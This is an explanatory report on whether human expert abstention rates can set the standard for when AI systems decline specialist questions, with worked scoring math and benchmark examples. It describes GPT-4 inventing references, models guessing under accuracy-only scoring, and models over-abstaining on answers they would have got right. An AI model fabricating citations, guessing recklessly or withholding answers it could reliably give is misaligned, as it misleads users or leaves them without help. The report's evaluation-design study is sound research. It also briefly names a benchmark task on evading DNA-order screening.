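# Human expert baselines as a reference point for when AI systems should abstain on specialist questions

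## What abstention and human expert baselines are

Some tests of AI systems on specialist questions let both the systems and human experts decline to answer. One such test is LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about recent biology papers. One of its questions is about mSandy2, a fluorescent protein in which the side chain of one amino acid, the leucine at position 63, fills a small cavity next to the part that gives off light. A side chain can settle into several shapes, called rotamers, which chemists label with short codes. The test-taker can choose tt, tp, pt or mp as the rotamer this leucine adopts, or a fifth option, "Insufficient information to answer this question".

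Hardly anyone knows the answer from memory. FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, wanted LitQA2 questions to have answers that appear in the body of a paper, not in its abstract, and ideally in only one paper. A biologist has to search for the passage, may not find it, and must eventually choose an answer or give up. An AI system has to make outwardly the same decision. *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks*, a blog post by Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), describes how their own system, PaperQA2, handled the mSandy2 question. Its first keyword search found one paper and two usable passages, so it ran a broader search, which found two more papers and four relevant passages. After any such search, the system can pick a rotamer or take the fifth option.

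*Automating Literature Research*, a set of slides by White (2025), shows why the fifth option is useful. Another LitQA2 question is about three amino acids that make a drug selective for the cancer-related protein KRAS over its close relatives. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, named three wrong amino acids and cited two invented references. A reader without the literature at hand could not have told this answer from a correct one.

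### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, either because the answerer does not know or because nobody could settle the question. In the first case, someone better informed might be able to answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of abstention in language models, gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram of body weight and who wants to know how much to give. Anyone who can multiply could work out the dose from the dog's weight, but the question doesn't include it, so no expert can answer. The paper separates such questions from those with no documented, commonly agreed answer, which more detail would not settle. Both kinds count as unanswerable questions because either the information given or present knowledge is too limited for anyone to determine an answer.

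*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), separates whether a question can be answered from how confident the model is in its answer. For a question *x* and a candidate answer *y*, it defines *a(x)* as the degree to which the question has an answer, and *c(x, y)* as the model's confidence in its own answer. Both range from 0 to 1. The system abstains fully if either is 0, and otherwise follows a rule chosen by its designer, such as a threshold. Only *c* depends on the model. Training on more of the existing literature can therefore raise *c*, but it won't supply a fact missing from the question, such as a dog's weight.

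The full formula has a third term, *h*, for how well the question and the answer fit human values, so the survey also counts a refusal to help with something dangerous as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. Their definition is more useful for a comparison with experts, because a model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may be able to explain it correctly, and its refusal is no evidence about the limits of its knowledge.

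Scoring tends not to distinguish between not knowing an answer and judging that a question can't be answered. LitQA2 includes some intentionally unanswerable questions, and choosing the fifth option is graded "Correct" on those and "Unsure" on all the others. A biologist who gives up after an hour therefore chooses the same option as one who is convinced that no paper contains the answer. Free-text answers are also hard to score because people and models hedge. Wen and colleagues describe "partial abstention", in which a model says it cannot answer and then guesses, and somebody has to decide how to count that. Kirichenko and colleagues had more than 35,000 unanswerable questions to process, so they used a small language model to judge the responses. It was right 88 percent of the time on a sample that people had labelled by hand.

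### Accuracy, coverage and precision

Once a test allows abstention, a single score no longer describes the result. Three quantities do the work:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all questions, with abstentions counted as not correct.
- Coverage is the share of questions on which the answerer gives an answer.
- Precision, also called selective accuracy, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions answered.

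Take a test of 100 questions. A system answers 80 of them, declines 20, and gets 60 right. Its coverage is 80/100, or 80 percent. Its precision is 60/80, or 75 percent. Its accuracy is 60/100, or 60 percent, which is 0.80 × 0.75. This is no accident of the numbers chosen. If *N* is the number of questions, *A* the number answered and *C* the number correct, then

*C/N = (A/N) × (C/A)*

because *A* cancels. Accuracy equals coverage times precision, and anyone who has two of the three figures can work out the third.

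Now suppose the testers remove the option to decline, which is called forced answering, and the system gets 5 of the remaining 20 questions right.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May decline | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Must answer | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100% | 65% | 65% |

Accuracy has risen by five points, and the number of wrong answers has gone from 20 to 35. Accuracy alone rewards guessing, because a guess can add a correct answer but can't take one away. A system can score 100 percent on precision by answering one question out of a hundred and getting it right, so precision alone rewards excessive abstention. Whether five more right answers justify fifteen more wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. That harm also determines the abstention threshold, which is the probability of being right below which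 abstaining scores better than answering.

Real results fit the formula, apart from small differences that rounding and averaging can explain. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on LitQA2, reports that PaperQA2 chose "insufficient information" in 21.9 percent of its answers, for a coverage of 78.1 percent, and that its precision was 85.2 percent. Multiplying coverage by precision gives 66.5 percent, and the reported accuracy was 66.0 percent.

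Terminology varies across the field. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, uses "reliable accuracy" for what this report calls precision, and recommends reading it alongside the abstention rate. Its "abstention precision" is a different measure despite the similar name. It is the share of a model's abstentions that fell on questions where none of the substantive options was right. A model can do well on either reliable accuracy or abstention precision and badly on the other.

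Calibration is how closely an answerer's stated confidence matches the rate at which the answers are correct. Someone who assigns 70 percent confidence to each of a hundred answers is well calibrated at that level if about seventy are correct. Many methods for making a model abstain depend on calibration. According to Wen and colleagues, they typically estimate the model's confidence and withhold any answer for which it falls below a threshold. If the estimate is poor, the model can withhold correct answers and give incorrect ones.

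### Human expert baselines

A human expert baseline is the measured performance of a group of qualified people on the same questions that a model faces. Benchmark makers report one because a model's score is hard to interpret on its own. An accuracy of 66 percent means something different if any graduate student would score 95 percent on the same questions than if a specialist would score 40 percent.

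*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives the fullest statement of the purpose of human baselines and proposes a three-step procedure. Researchers first test the system on a broad range of cognitive tasks. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Finally, they place the system within the distribution of human scores by the percentage of people it outperforms. The paper proposes covering ten faculties this way, including metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own thinking and the ability to monitor and control it. Knowing when to decline to answer is part of metacognition, which the paper lists among the areas where existing benchmarks leave large gaps.

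One proposed sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Testing such a sample on the rotamer of leucine 63 would mainly show that the public doesn't know the answer, so makers of specialist tests look for experts. The nine people who took LitQA2 had, or were studying for, a PhD in biology or a related science.

Even after experts have been recruited, "the baseline" can mean different numbers. For LitQA2 it is the average of the nine experts. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in planning and interpreting experiments, had at least two of its 24 researchers attempt each task and used the best attempt as the expert baseline. A system could comfortably beat the average expert and still score below the best. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that any claim of "human-level" performance depends on the benchmark and the sample of people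 behind it. For chemistry and biology evaluations, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline must explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

### Comparison and standard

People use a human expert baseline both to compare a model's performance with that of experts and to set a standard for how the model should behave. For accuracy, the difference between these uses rarely causes trouble, because more correct answers are better and the experts' score is simply a score to beat. A higher or lower abstention rate, however, is not better in itself. Whether declining 20 questions in a hundred is better than declining 10 depends on which questions they were and how much harm wrong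 answers would have done. Calling a model overcautious or reckless therefore requires some idea of how much it should abstain, and the experts' record is an obvious place to look for one.

On LitQA2, human experts had a precision of 73.8 percent against PaperQA2's 85.2, a significant difference, and an accuracy of 67.7 percent against 66.0, which was not significant. Skarlinski and colleagues describe the precision result as superhuman. That claim compares scores on one test and doesn't depend on how often either side should have declined to answer. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build AI agents for business tasks, describes each of its human attempts as a "comparison point", not a gold solution. Its AI system trailed the stronger of two human attempts on most tasks.

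Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) come much closer to using the expert as a standard in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They built a benchmark of 2,079 questions about images and documents and made a little under half of them unanswerable by hiding, corrupting or contradicting the evidence. They scored systems with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which a perfect system scores 1 and random abstention scores 0. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.34. Their chart also has a line at 0.83, the "human expert oracle", and they interpret the gap as how much current systems still have to improve.

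Madhusudhan and colleagues had no humans take the test and instead derived their human expert baseline from assumptions, partly by extrapolating from human scores on other benchmarks. They assumed that an expert would correctly answer 78.9 percent of the answerable image questions and 90 percent of the answerable document questions, decline 98.5 percent of the unanswerable questions, and never decline when the evidence is present. When they varied the 78.9 percent figure, the baseline moved only between 0.79 and 0.87. They did not vary the assumption that an expert always answers when the evidence is present, which describes how a good expert should behave and is not based on observing real experts.

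Every question in their benchmark has a label that settles whether abstaining is right, so the imagined expert serves only as a performance target. Most specialist questions have no such label. The mSandy2 question has an answer in some paper, but the answer key doesn't show whether a system that has found three papers and six passages should commit to an answer. Using the experts' behavior in place of the missing label requires an argument from what the experts did to what the model should do, and that argument has four premises.

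1. Researchers can measure expert abstention reliably. If equally qualified people sat the same test, they would decline about as often, and on much the same questions.
2. Experts abstain well. They decline where they would probably have been wrong and answer where they are probably right.
3. Experts and models face the same choice. They have the same question and the same option to decline, and they stand to gain or lose the same by a right answer, a wrong one or none.
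4. What is right for the expert is right for the model. Where an expert ought to decline, a model in the same position ought to decline too.

Conclusion: a model ought to abstain on a specialist question when human experts abstain on it.

A looser version of the conclusion is that the model should abstain about as often as the experts do, regardless of which questions it declines. If an expert and a model each decline 20 out of 100 questions, but none of the same ones, the model satisfies this version and fails the stricter one on every question the expert declined.

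Even if experts and models face the same choice, the right choice for one may be wrong for the other. The choice is the same if the test has the same wording, options, scoring, time limit and tools, which a laboratory could in principle arrange. Experts and models may still bring different knowledge to an identical test. A biologist who has never worked on fluorescent proteins may be right to decline the mSandy2 question, but that doesn't settle whether a system with access to the relevant paper should answer it.

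## When abstaining is the right choice

A biologist or an AI system should decide whether to answer the mSandy2 question by weighing how likely the answer is to be right against how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ is the wrong-answer penalty. Let *p* be the probability that the answerer's best answer is right. Someone who answers gains 1 point with probability *p* and loses λ points with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected score from answering is

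*p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ*

Abstaining scores 0 for certain. Answering is therefore the better choice when *p(1 + λ) − λ* is greater than 0, which rearranges to

*p > λ/(1 + λ)*

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. The table lists this threshold for three penalties, along with the expected score of a blind guess among five options, where *p* is 20 percent.

| Penalty λ | Abstention threshold | Expected score of a blind guess among five |
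|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.2 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 |
| 5 | 83.3% | −3.8 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess can't lose points, so nobody should abstain. With a penalty of 1 point, people should answer only when they are more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 5, one wrong answer cancels five right ones, so they need to be right more than five times in six. A blind guess among five options breaks even at a penalty of a quarter of a point. Someone who can rule out three of the five options and guesses between the other two breaks even at a penalty of 1 but loses 2 points on average at a penalty of 5.

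The same arithmetic applies to the 100-question example in the previous section. The system scores 60 − 20λ when it may decline and 65 − 35λ when it must answer, and the two scores are equal when λ is 1/3. At that penalty the threshold is 25 percent, which is also the share of the 20 withheld answers that turned out to be right. The system should therefore have guessed on those 20 questions if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a third of the credit for a right one, and declined them if it is more.

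Outside a test there are no points, and λ stands for a ratio of consequences. Write *R*, *W* and *A* for the value to the user of a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Then

*λ = (A − W)/(R − A)*

The value of abstaining, *A*, appears in both the numerator and the denominator of λ, so the threshold depends on what happens after the answerer declines. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 and a wrong one −10. If declining leaves the user with nothing, *A* is 0, λ is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. If declining sends the user to a specialist who nearly always knows the answer, *A* might be 8. Then λ is 18/2, or 9, and the threshold rises to 90 percent, even though a wrong answer does the same harm.

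The rule also depends on the true probability of being right, which an answerer can only estimate. Under a penalty of 5, a model that is 90 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time will apply the rule correctly, choose to answer, and lose an average of 1.4 points per question.

### Chow's rule and the curve of error against coverage

C. K. Chow proved a general form of this rule in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. A recognition machine has to assign each pattern to a category, such as a letter of the alphabet, or reject it. Under Chow's rule, the machine calculates the probability of each category given the pattern, and rejects the pattern if the highest probability is below a cut-off. The cut-off depends on the relative penalties for errors and rejections, and is λ/(1 + λ) with the scoring used here. Chow showed that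 no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

Chow also examined how errors fall as rejections rise. For example, a test-taker might face 100 questions and know the chance of being right on each: 95 percent on 40 of them, 80 percent on 30, 60 percent on 20 and 20 percent on the last 10. If declining is allowed, it is sensible to answer the questions with the highest chances first and decline the rest after some point. Each row of the table shows the expected results for one possible stopping point.

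| Answers questions with *p* of at least | Coverage | Wrong answers | Precision | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 2 | 95% | 38 | 36 | **28** |
| 80% | 70% | 8 | 89% | 62 | 54 | 22 |
| 60% | 90% | 16 | 82% | 74 | **58** | −6 |
| 20% | 100% | 24 | 76% | **76** | 52 | −44 |

The error–coverage curve plots wrong answers against coverage. It rises slowly and then steepens, because the first 40 questions add only 2 errors and the last 10 add 8. The slope at any point is the chance that the next answer will be wrong. The answerer should stop where that chance reaches 1/(1 + λ), which is the same rule written in terms of errors.

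The height of the curve at full coverage depends on how much the answerer knows, and its bend depends on how well the answerer can tell which answers are likely to be right. Someone who knew as much as the first test-taker but couldn't tell which answers were likely to be right would have to choose 40 questions at random. That person's curve would be a straight line, with 9.6 errors on average at 40 questions, compared with the first test-taker's 2.

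An abstention rate only fixes a position along the horizontal axis. As the penalty rises from 0 to 1 to 5, the test-taker in the table should decline 0, 10 and then 60 percent of the questions, with no change in knowledge. So when a group of experts declines 20 percent of a test, that rate depends on what they know, how well they know it, and how serious they think a mistake would be.

### Opposite choices under the same rule

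In the threshold rule, λ can be the same for everyone who takes a test, but *p* depends on who is answering. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, that what is right for the expert is right for the model.

In this example, a biologist and an AI system have two questions to answer, with a penalty of 1. One is the mSandy2 question. The biologist has never worked on fluorescent proteins, while the system has found the right paper. The other is about which of several handling mistakes ruined a batch of cells. People learn this at the bench and seldom write it down. The probabilities are invented, and both parties know their own exactly.

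| Question | Biologist's *p* | System's *p* | Biologist should | System should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotamer in mSandy2 | 30% | 90% | decline | answer |
| Ruined cells | 90% | 30% | answer | decline |

The system and the biologist can each expect 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8 points, from the one question they answer. If the system copies the biologist instead, it declines the question it would probably get right and answers the one it would probably get wrong, for an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. With a penalty of 5 points for a wrong answer, the system's expected score would be 0.4 if it followed its own probabilities and −3.2 if it copied the biologist. Both have judged their chances correctly, but they know different things, so they should abstain on opposite questions.

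The looser version of the argument, which requires only that the model abstain about as often as the experts, also fails. In this example, the model and the experts each decline half the questions, with an expected precision of 90 percent and an expected accuracy of 45 percent. A results table with all three figures would show two identical rows, and only a question-by-question record would show that each answered the questions the other declined.

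Models with the same abstention rate can also differ in how well they choose which questions to decline. Suppose two models would each get 70 of 100 questions right if forced to answer them all, and each declines 20. The first declines only questions it would have got wrong, and finishes with 70 right and 10 wrong. The second declines only questions it would have got right, and finishes with 50 right and 30 wrong. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, they score 60 and 20. Their precision also differs in this case (87.5 percent against 62.5), but an evaluator who checked only whether each model's abstention rate matched the experts' 20 percent would pass both.

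The system and the biologist can abstain at different rates and both be choosing well. If the system had a 90 percent chance of being right on the question about the cells as well, it should answer both questions, while the biologist still declines one. An observer who judged the system by the biologist's rate would wrongly call it reckless.

The fourth premise, that a model should decline where an expert should *if it is in the same position*, is true if the same position includes the same chance of being right. But it is then of little use, because checking whether a model is in the expert's position requires an estimate of the model's own chance of being right, and anyone who has that estimate can compare it with the threshold directly. If the same position means only the same question under the same test conditions, the premise would be useful, but the two-question example refutes it.

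An expert's abstention can still be a reason to lower an estimate of *p*, the model's chance of answering correctly, because questions that defeat experts are often hard for models too. This is especially true when the model's own confidence is a poor guide. If an expert declines because nobody could know the answer, that finding applies to the model as well, since *p* is zero for everybody on an unanswerable question.

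### How evaluations set the stakes

Every scoring scheme sets a value of λ, even if its designers didn't choose one deliberately. Plain accuracy sets λ to 0, so it rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares such scoring to a school exam that deducts no marks for wrong answers.

The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*), proves that when an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even there "I don't know" could earn less than a passable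 reply with factual errors.

Their clearest illustration uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and two small OpenAI models.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini. The last column applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and there GPT-5-mini scores far higher, though still below the zero that a model would get for declining every question. o4-mini scores higher only when the penalty is below about 0.08, so a user should prefer it only if they think a wrong answer does less than a tenth as much harm as a right one does good.

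GPT-5-mini was also right to abstain on most of the questions it declined. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, its non-answers fell to 1.5 percent and its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right, so its withheld answers would have been correct roughly one time in ten. This estimate is approximate because the two figures come from separate runs, but a success rate of one in ten is well below the threshold for answering under any penalty much above 0.1.

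That instruction to guess is an example of what the paper calls an open rubric, a question that comes with its own scoring rules. With a closed rubric, the test-taker has to guess the rules. An open-rubric question might state that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and the model should therefore abstain if it is less than 50 percent likely to be right. The rules can also give credit for abstaining. A test that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining has the same 75 percent threshold as a test that gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts 3 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining.

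Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). They added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 49 to 42 percent. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four scores on the same answers, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28 per question. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a change that improves scores once errors are penalized. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard helped at every level they tried, from 0 to 9. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question, although they mostly abstained more as the stated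 penalty rose.

The stated penalty sets the standard, so no human has to take the test. A model falls short of that standard if it answers when its chance of being right is too low or declines when that chance is high enough.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported test of factual recall from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, already works in roughly this way. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and engineering, meant to be hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 is wrong, and a model that says it would need to check a table has abstained.

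Jackson and colleagues' main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of questions and multiplied by 100. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as 0. Because a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the threshold is 50 percent, and answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is higher than that. They chose this penalty themselves and did not compare any model with a human expert. They acknowledge as a drawback that a model declining every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of the 36 they tested. They suggest that a future version could cut the penalty to half a point, which would lower the threshold to a third.

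The models aren't told the size of the penalty, only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which is true for any penalty above zero. A model that declines to answer when it is 60 percent sure has followed the instructions reasonably, but it gives up an expected 0.2 points. By the standard of Kalai and colleagues, the test doesn't have an open rubric, even though it penalizes wrong answers.

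Alongside the main score, Artificial Analysis publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is really a guessing rate. The formula is

*wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)*

The denominator of the guessing rate is every question that the model did not get fully right. News reports that quote the rate without explaining this make it easy to misread as a share of all questions or of the questions answered. The system in the earlier example, with 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 declined, was wrong on 20 percent of all questions and in 25 percent of its answers, but its guessing rate is 20/40, or 50 percent.

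Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, dropping questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting ambiguous ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that two Google models had the lowest guessing rates on the revised version, Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave guessing rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The 59 percent applies only to the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to get right, and the model had the second-highest accuracy of any on the test.

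The rate also changes quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier set of questions.

The penalty affects how two leading models rank. Gemini 4 Carbon had the top main score in October, at 54. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, but a main score of 46. The other figures in the table are calculated from the published ones and are approximate because of rounding.

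| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Guessing rate | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 56 | 54 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 57 | 46 | −42 |

With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues considered, the two models score almost the same. With a penalty of 5, they are nearly 80 points apart. Judging whether Fable 5.1 answered too often therefore requires deciding how heavily to penalize a mistake.

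The guessing rate can't show whether a model was right to answer either. The benchmark's page describes it as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined, which treats every wrong answer as one the model should have withheld. Under the threshold rule, whether a model should answer depends on its chance of being right, not on how the answer turns out. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. It should answer all of them, but it will get about 40 wrong and decline none, so its guessing rate will be 100 percent. If it declined all 100 instead, its guessing rate would be 0, even though it should have answered every question.

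Combining the guessing rate with accuracy makes the penalty for a wrong answer vary between models. In its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the complement of the guessing rate a weight of 5 percent. If a model gets half of the questions right, replacing one abstention in every hundred questions with a wrong answer lowers its score by 0.1 index points. If it gets 80 percent right, the same change lowers its score by 0.25 points, because the extra error is divided by a smaller number of questions it didn't get right. The penalty for an extra mistake therefore rises with accuracy, and it is hard to think of a user whose interests would justify that.

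### Whether expert practice can supply the stakes

The best objection to this approach is that the threshold rule requires a penalty for wrong answers, which users don't state and hardly anyone knows. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and they count closed rubrics' resemblance to real use as an advantage. They also note that making up an acronym's expansion does less harm than making up an elevator's weight limit, and that OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 100 percent.

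Experienced professionals, by contrast, routinely act on a sense of the stakes. A pharmacist who is 90 percent sure of a dose might confirm it for a healthy adult but refuse to confirm it for a newborn without checking. The pharmacist has probably never put a number on λ, but has seen or heard what happens when a newborn gets the wrong dose. On this view, experts' habit of declining is worth copying because it reflects knowledge of consequences that nobody has written down.

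I think the objection is right about the experts' knowledge, but it supports copying their threshold, not their abstentions. The pharmacist's behavior implies a penalty below 9 for the adult and above 9 for the newborn, since a penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 9/(1 + 9), or 90 percent. We can infer this only because the example includes how sure the pharmacist was; an abstention rate alone isn't enough. The test-taker in the error–coverage table, who declines 10 percent of the questions, must be using a penalty between 0.25 and 1.5. Another test-taker, with a 99 percent chance of being right on 90 questions and a 90 percent chance on the other 10, might also decline 10 percent, but their penalty would have to be between 9 and 99. To infer the stakes from expert behavior, researchers need the experts' chances of being right on individual questions, which they can get from well-calibrated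 confidence ratings or forced answering.

Researchers also need to observe experts where the stakes are real. People may abstain quite differently on a benchmark, where a pharmacist who gets a newborn's dose wrong only loses a point. Even at work, some of a professional's caution protects the professional from lawsuits or embarrassment, and patients have no reason to want a model to imitate that part. A pharmacist who declines to answer can also look the dose up and respond two minutes later, but if a model without access to the reference book declines, a parent may be left with no answer.

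Suppose researchers could overcome these difficulties and establish that good pharmacists act as if the penalty for getting a newborn's dose wrong were 20. A model could then adopt the corresponding threshold of 20/21, or about 95 percent. But it would have to apply that threshold to its own chance of being right, so it might well decline to give a dose that every pharmacist knows by heart and give one that most of them would look up.

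## Recruiting experts and measuring their performance

The argument's first premise is that researchers can measure expert abstention reliably, which is true only if equally qualified people behave alike on the same test. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to decide who is qualified, persuade some of them to take a test, and make sure they try. Most published baselines record only how many questions the experts got right, but an abstention rate would come from the same people under the same conditions, so the faults of these baselines would affect it too.

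To make a human baseline, researchers define the kind of expert they want, check that applicants qualify, and assign questions, often by subfield. They set a time limit, choose which tools to allow, fix the pay, and usually forbid help from AI. They then combine the individual scores into one number. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, counted 146 that presented a human baseline and 305 that did not.

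### Three expert baselines

GPQA is a 2023 set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers wanted questions that nobody could answer with a web search alone. From the New World's critical commentary *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* explains that they confirmed that highly skilled people from other fields failed. Experts in a question's own field got 65 percent right, while the skilled non-experts got 34 percent. Guessing at random among the four options would get 25 percent. "Expert" here describes a person's relation to a question, so a chemist with a doctorate is an expert on the chemistry questions and a skilled non-expert on the biology ones.

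Even this much-quoted baseline has no settled value. The experts' score rises to 74 percent if mistakes they did not dispute count as agreement with the answer key. On the remaining 26 percent, either the expert or the key could be wrong. OpenAI has since given the expert baseline as 70 percent. That figure may come from its own panel, because OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* describes recruiting people with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 especially hard GPQA questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the original 65 and 34 percent for GPQA Diamond, although those scores are from the whole test and may not hold for the selection. A model that scored 68 percent would have been above the 65 percent baseline but below the other two. These differences no longer matter for leading models, because Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45 percent in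 September 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) covers practical problems in the virology laboratory. According to eWeek, it had 322 questions, and the people who took it had a PhD in virology or were working on one. Götting and colleagues compared each virologist with AI models on questions from that virologist's own specialty. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for a question they had not seen before and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague. They averaged 22.2 percent.

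Strict scoring helps explain why specialists scored so low in their own field. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the test-taker has to identify every true one. If a question has seven statements and an expert has an 81 percent chance of judging each correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.81⁷, or about 23 percent. A virologist who scored 22 percent may therefore have judged four in five statements correctly. The format also hides partial knowledge, since someone who is sure of six statements and has no idea about the seventh still has to mark it true or false.

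Matching questions to specialists changes what the human score means. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recent AI model, also uses a sister test on dangerous pathogens and notes that the human score on that test reflects each expert's own subset of the questions. A model answers all the questions, so it is compared with different specialists on different questions. No single virologist could be expected to match the panel's score across the whole test.

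Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, give the fullest account of how they ran a panel. Their benchmark has three tasks that combine biology with programming:

- designing DNA fragments that will assemble into a longer sequence
- disguising fragments from the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders
- writing a script for a robot that handles liquids

Liu and colleagues required experts to have a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry. They also required at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python, and they checked résumés. Experts had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. To enforce a ban on AI assistance, Liu and colleagues used the screenshot feature of Upwork, a freelancing platform, and compared submissions by hand with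 answers from AI models.

The experts averaged 33 percent on fragment design, 22 percent on evading screening and 20 percent on the robot task, and every model tested beat the median expert on all three. Liu and colleagues suspect that the format lowered the biologists' scores. Specialists normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated web tool rather than a script, and some submissions failed because of programming errors.

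| Test | Who counted as an expert | Mean expert score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Holder of, or candidate for, a PhD in the question's field | 65% | Agreement with the answer key on questions that defeated skilled outsiders |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Holder of, or candidate for, a virology PhD | 22.2% | Faultless answers within the expert's own specialty, in half an hour or less |
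| ABC-Bench | Biologist with a PhD or equivalent, and two years of Python | 20–33% | Biology done through code, in five hours or less |

Liu and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and that different groups would score differently. "Equally qualified" in the first premise therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies a field, a level of training and a relation to the questions. Any abstention rate applies only to the group defined this way.

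### Scarce specialists

Narrower fields have fewer people qualified to take the test, so researchers relax their definition of an expert. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results, matched its panelists to subfields, but about a quarter of them had no doctorate.

Seniority is not a reliable guide to how well an expert will perform. *DeepFact* (2026) chose current PhD students as the specialists who would check factual claims in AI-written research reports, because more senior researchers had often been less attuned to fine detail in pilot tests. *Xpertbench* (2026) required the people who would write and mark its tasks to have at least three years of practical experience, then gave them a proficiency exam and a trial task. An exam can identify applicants who are less capable than their credentials suggest. But if researchers used one to pick a baseline panel, they would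 be selecting people partly for testing well and then reporting the panel's scores as typical of the profession.

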